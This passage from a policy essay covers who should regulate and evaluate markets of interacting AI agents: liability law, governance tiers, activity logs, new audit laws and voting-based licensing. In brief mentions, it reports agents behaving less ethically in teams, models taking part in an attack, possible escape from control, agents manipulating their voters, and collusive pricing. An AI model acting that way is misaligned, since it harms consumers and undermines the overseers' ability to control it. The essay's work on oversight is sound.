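The EU also regulates some platforms directly. Its Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Amazon's marketplace since 2024, forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products above similar ones from other sellers. It also requires them to pass users' data to other services when users ask. This might help a shopper's agent, but the law predates the spread of shopping agents and has no rule on whether a platform may block them.

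Liability law instead compensates people after a harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, argues that this law and the EU's AI Act both assume a single system with a known developer. But an agent from company X may hand part of a task to an agent from company Y, which calls on a third from company Z. No person chose that combination, and the user's company may not know that Y and Z were involved.

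Older legal doctrines fit such chains badly. The law on defective components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its staff assumes that somebody authorised what they did. Courts can divide blame among several wrongdoers, but only if they can find out what each contributed. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records of which agent did what. Such records would help a traveller whose booking went wrong, but they would do little about high prices, because the sellers' agents never hand work to one another and each agent's record would show only lawful decisions.

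### Who can act where

The right rule-maker depends on how much the agents' owners already have in common. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tiers on this basis in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Australian government commissioned from the non-profit Gradient Institute. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Tier | Shared governance | Example | Who can change the rules |
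|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | A team of agents inside a consultancy | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | A marketplace where many firms' agents trade | The members or the operator |
| Open | No central authority | Agents booking tables across the internet | Nobody alone |

Reid and colleagues show policymakers who can act on each risk, including risks that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can control, but they make no policy recommendations. Their central finding is that an organisation loses control step by step as its agents deal with more outsiders. They don't directly analyse deals between two consumers' agents, and they leave out cases where people deliberately break rules they have accepted. These are two of the situations where a public authority might matter most.

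The tiers still help show where public rules would add something. When one company owns all the agents, it can fix the problem itself, and liability gives it a reason to do so. The teams of Claude agents that behaved less ethically than single agents would fall into this group. In such cases, a regulator can add little beyond making sure the company pays for any harm to outsiders.

A marketplace's operator can act quickly, and it can use the deposits, contracts and mediators that work in experiments. But its members and customers can't count on it to use this power for their benefit, or for the benefit of people outside the market. A public authority could leave the detailed rules to the operator but forbid a few practices, such as sharing competitors' confidential data. It could also require the operator to justify excluding rival agents. Amazon would then have to provide evidence of the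 security risks it says Comet creates, and Perplexity would have to respond to that evidence.

The open internet has no operator, so public rules face the least competition from private ones there. They are also hardest to enforce there, because an agent may run in a country that ignores them. Registering agents is a sensible first step, since fines and compensation are impossible if nobody can find an agent's owner. A government could begin with agents that spend money, because banks and payment companies already have to check who owns each account.

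## Who should evaluate the outcomes?

An authority could use a register of agents to identify whom to fine, but somebody must first find out whether anything is wrong. Oversight involves three tasks: measuring what happened, judging whether it is acceptable, and ordering a change if it isn't.

Measuring outcomes, judging them and changing them require different strengths. Suppose that after shops adopt pricing agents, headphones cost 10 euros more and arrive a day sooner. Working out how much of each change the agents caused takes data and statistics. Deciding whether faster delivery is worth 10 euros is a value judgement, and people will accept it more readily from someone who can speak for the buyers and the shops. Stopping the agents from reading one another's prices takes legal authority or control of the marketplace.

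Other fields already divide this work between separate bodies. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can impose them on airlines. The Board can therefore criticise the FAA's own rules, which the FAA's staff might hesitate to do. Claimants can't use the Board's reports as evidence in damages suits, so airlines have less reason to hide what went wrong.

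The drawback is that a finding may not lead to any action. American law partly addresses this by requiring the transport department to respond to each of the Board's recommendations within 90 days, though the department can reject them. A platform could have a similar duty to reply publicly to an evaluator's findings.

### Six possible evaluators

The table gives a rough judgement of who could do these tasks for a market of agents.

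| Evaluator | Access to data | Competence | Independence | Legitimacy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own models | High | Low | Low | Can change the model |
| Platforms | Everything in their own market | High | Low | Low | Can change the market's rules |
| Independent evaluators | What firms choose to share | High for models | Medium | Low to medium | None |
| Public AI institutes | Mostly what developers choose to share | High for models | Fairly high | Medium | Usually none |
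| Competition and financial regulators | Can demand records | High for markets, lower for AI | High | High | Orders and fines |
| Affected people | Their own experience | Low without help | Free of the firms, but not neutral | High | Votes, complaints and lawsuits |

Developers and platforms can run experiments that outsiders can't. Anthropic could run four copies of its employees' market to compare models, but it also chose which models to include.

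The ticket marketplace StubHub ran a much larger experiment in 2015. Half its American visitors saw the full price immediately, and the other half saw the fees only at checkout. Those who saw the fees late spent about 21% more, and StubHub then showed the fees late to everyone. Few outsiders could have measured the effect so precisely. But the company judged the result by its revenue, and a body representing buyers might have chosen the other design.

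Independent evaluators don't sell the product they examine, but they may depend on the company that does. METR, a non-profit, investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's models took part. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but a company that provides free access voluntarily can refuse it next time, and a model may overlook faults that it shares with other models in its family.

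Public institutes have their own budgets, and their governments can give them secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily gave the British and American AI safety institutes access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they jointly tested for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, among other things. Such tests of one developer's model would not reveal how it affects prices when it trades with a rival developer's model.

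Financial regulators have examined interactions among many firms' machines. After the 2010 flash crash, two American regulators gathered trading records from across the market to work out what had happened, but this took them almost five months.

If affected people pool their records, they can discover things that no single user would notice. In a study published in 2025, researchers at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used data protection law to obtain their records from the company. Most earned less per hour after Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm. The drivers had volunteered, so they may not be typical, and they needed the researchers to analyse the data. Someone without an account, such as a person who lives next to a holiday flat, has no records to request.

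When agents from different firms deal with each other, regulators are best placed to obtain the measurements, because only they can demand records from everyone involved. They can hire independent evaluators to do the technical work. Their legal authority does not determine how much a day's faster delivery is worth, so a legislature or the people affected could make that judgement.

### Evidence that no single firm holds

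The power to demand records is useful only if the records exist and can be combined. Suppose two shops each raise their prices on 36 days in a year. Neither record looks unusual on its own. If the shops chose the days independently, their increases would fall on the same day about 4 times. If an evaluator combines the records and finds 30 such days, something probably links the two shops. The link may be a supplier that raised its own prices on those days, so the evaluator also needs to see the shops' costs.

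Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, set out three ways to produce such evidence:

- An agent identifier is a label that accompanies an agent's actions, such as a request to buy something. It may reveal only that some agent is involved, or point to a particular agent and its user, developer and deployer (the firm that runs the agent for users). It can also link to an "agent card" that lists past incidents, test results or the tools the agent can use.
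- Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen. It suits clear rules, such as spending limits, because the software must decide at once whether to step in.
- Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so that investigators can trace a harm afterwards.

High prices and unequal bargains build up slowly, so logs matter most for evaluating them. The shop where an agent buys can log how many other agents did the same thing, and the deployer can log what the agent did elsewhere. An evaluator can match the two logs using the agent's identifier. Without it, ten agents with one owner could look like ten competitors.

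Logs also have to be kept long enough for evaluators to use them. Chan and colleagues point out that some deployers promise business customers not to keep any, and that Google kept logs for 72 hours under its version of this promise. Under that policy, an evaluator studying a year of rents would have only three days of records. Some harms may appear after an agent has stopped running, or after its user has replaced it with another that continues the same work.

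Companies have since built parts of this system for payments. In 2025, Google announced a protocol in which users digitally sign a record of what their agent may buy, and Visa announced one that lets a shop check whether a visiting agent is trusted. Records like these could have shown whether the man selling the keyboard had approved the pickup. They are less useful for judging how well an agent bargains, because that requires knowing which offers it turned down or never asked for.

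Stock markets show what a complete system involves. In 2012, the US securities regulator ordered exchanges and brokers to build a "consolidated audit trail" that tracks every order in shares and options across all trading venues. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020, and by 2024 it cost more than $200 million a year to run. In 2025, after objections about privacy, the regulator stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

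The privacy problem would be worse with personal agents, since a log of everything an agent does for someone is nearly a log of that person's life. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each evaluator only as much detail as its task needs. An evaluator checking whether users of a cheap model pay more needs only the average price paid by each model's users. An authority compensating those who overpaid needs their names, but it could be required to convince an independent adjudicator before getting them. Users could also place their records in a trust, whose representatives would decide who may see them.

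The records should go to the evaluator, not to other firms, because competitors could use each other's records to detect price cuts.

This system would miss some agents, because people can download a model and run an agent on their own computers, with no deployer to keep a log. Companies that rent out computing power might notice a very large group of such agents, but not a thousand small ones in people's homes. Chan and colleagues present their measures as options that need more study, and don't call for governments to impose them immediately.

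### What the new audit laws cover

Most evaluations of AI examine one system at a time. *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of discussions among researchers, notes that evaluations rarely consider interactions between AI systems and calls for tests with several agents at once. The laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also mostly deal with one system at a time.

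| Law | Whom it examines | Duty | Dealings between different firms' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Yearly audit from 2028 | Not covered |
| California SB 813 | Anyone who hires a verifier | None, hiring one is voluntary | Possible, but nobody has to check them |
| California AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | Registration from 2029 | Not covered |
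| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Each model's provider | Must cooperate if the European Commission investigates | Only as a risk from one provider's model |

The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the strictest of the three American ones. It is modelled on the earlier laws in California and New York but adds a requirement for independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

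In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded final passage, the audit applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

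The framework only has to address "catastrophic" risks. These are risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, crimes a model commits without supervision, or a model escaping control. If pricing agents raised the rent of 10 million tenants by $10 a month, the tenants would lose $1.2 billion a year, but the auditor would have no reason to investigate because there would be no single incident and no property damage.

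SB 813 could reach further because it doesn't limit which kinds of risk can be assessed. By 2028, a California state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A marketplace could hire one to examine all the agents that trade on it, but under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to. The verifiers must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they don't have to report what they find.

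A marketplace that suspects its own rules are harming buyers has little reason to pay for proof. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves an early draft of the bill that would have rewarded certification by having courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence. This makes certification less attractive, but it also prevents a lenient verifier from shielding a company from lawsuits.

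From January 2029, the companion law allows only registered auditors to sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the rules they must follow. For example, an auditor may not check its own work, and its report must describe any important evidence it could not obtain. The last rule could help in evaluating interacting agents, because an auditor who saw only one side of a million negotiations would have to say so.

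The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published a year earlier, lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider. The Commission could therefore examine how a model behaves toward its rivals. But the EU's AI Act reserves the strongest measures for "systemic" risks, and higher prices for a product such as headphones would be very unlikely to qualify.

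The Commission is also the EU's competition authority, so it can investigate a whole sector and demand records from every firm in it. This older power suits the problem of prices better than any of the new AI laws.

According to Reid and colleagues, other safeguards depend on work that is still lacking, including evaluations of many agents together and standards for identifying agents. Auditors could do some of these evaluations without new legal powers. For example, an auditor could test a developer's newest model against rivals' models in a simulated market, as Lee did, before shops adopt it, though such a test can't replace records of real deals.

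### Where public judgement fits

Measurements can't determine how large a gap between strong and weak agents is acceptable. One way to decide is to convene a citizens' jury, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence, question experts and deliberate for several days. In 2019, researchers and Britain's data protection regulator ran two juries of 18 people to ask when an AI system should be able to explain its decisions, even if that made it less accurate. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice.

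The jurors had five days to consider four cases, so a jury could never review all the deals that agents make in a single morning. It could instead set a standard, for instance that users of a free agent should not pay more than 5% above the average, and evaluators could check whether outcomes meet it. The organisers also have a lot of influence, because they choose the experts and word the question. If the public is evenly divided, about one in four juries of 18 will split 12 to 6 or more unevenly by chance, so a close decision needs several juries.

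*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving affected people direct control of an agent. At regular intervals, these people spend a special currency to support or oppose the agent. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin and reaches a minimum, the agent receives a licence for a limited amount of computing. The chips that run the agent enforce the limit, so the agent stops when the licence runs out. Independent safety experts set a ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

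To keep the rich from dominating, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and one opponent gives 36. The supporters give less in total, 20 units, but their support counts as (5 × 2)² = 100, while the opposition counts as 6² = 36. The difference is 64, so the agent may run if the required margin is no more than 64.

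The formula works only if each person has one identity. If the opponent could pose as nine people who give 4 units each, the opposition would count as (9 × 2)² = 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system prevents this. In their view, the main open problem is that the agent itself might manipulate the people who vote on it.

They don't claim that the method suits every agent. An agent fits better the more of these conditions it meets:

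- The people it affects form a limited group that others can identify, and that group has the standing to decide.
- Its effects matter but are reversible.
- It can do more if it gets more computing.
- Some people want it to run and others don't.
- Someone can credibly establish what it did and whether it caused harm.
- It runs repeatedly, so people can reconsider.

An agent that distributes electricity on a city's grid meets the criteria well. Chandra and colleagues rate agents that moderate an online community as a medium fit, because people will disagree about whether a decision was harmful. They exclude personal assistants because each serves one person. They also exclude trading agents that compete against one another, because no group has a legitimate claim to vote on them.

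These exclusions cover most of the agents that bargain and set prices, but some of the reasons for them are stronger than others. A city's tenants and landlords are an identifiable group, and they disagree about rent software. The bigger obstacle is that recommending a rent takes hardly any computing, so a cap on computing would not limit the harm. Tenants and landlords could instead vote on a rule, such as whether the software may use competitors' data. A personal assistant may serve one person, but thousands of assistants can crowd a road or fill a restaurant with phantom bookings. The proposal models a single agent, so a vote on each assistant would not address their combined effects.

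Voting doesn't remove the need for experts either. The chips can prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether it hurt anyone. Chandra and colleagues leave that question to a trusted judge, whose findings people can challenge and appeal. The harm from high prices is often spread out, delayed and disputed, and Chandra and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for harm with any of these features.

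The compensation rules would also leave some victims out. The deployer pledges a sum in advance, and if the agent causes harm while complying with its licence, the deployer loses that sum but owes nothing more. Only people who suffered harm and had contributed to the opposition get a share, so a harmed neighbour who had never heard of the vote would receive nothing. The limit on liability gives companies a reason to accept the scheme, but a legislature could keep that incentive and still let everyone harmed claim a share.

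The proposal is theoretical, and its proofs concern the incentives of people who understand the rules. It is an open question whether busy people would take part month after month. If only those with a strong interest took part, the result would represent them and not the whole community.

### Who pays the evaluator?

METR's bill for using OpenAI's models gives an idea of what evaluation costs. A 0.1% levy on the American online sales that eMarketer expects agents to handle in 2026 would raise $1.44 million, enough to cover three such bills with little left for staff. The levy would raise more as the market grew. For now, it makes sense to examine a few large markets thoroughly and to exempt small firms from audits, as Illinois does.

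Expertise is also scarce, and most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. California's working groups on verification must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors know where to look for each other's faults, but they all benefit if the tests are cheap and easy to pass. The state agency must also consult consumer groups and labour organisations, but only "as appropriate".

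An evaluator is at risk of capture whenever the company it examines chooses and pays it. Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an evaluator's independence can matter. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

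Auditing an AI company takes more judgement than measuring smoke, and there may be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random. The central fund and the rechecks would work even with few auditors. Illinois could have developers pay into such a fund before the first audits in 2028, and let a state agency choose each developer's auditor.
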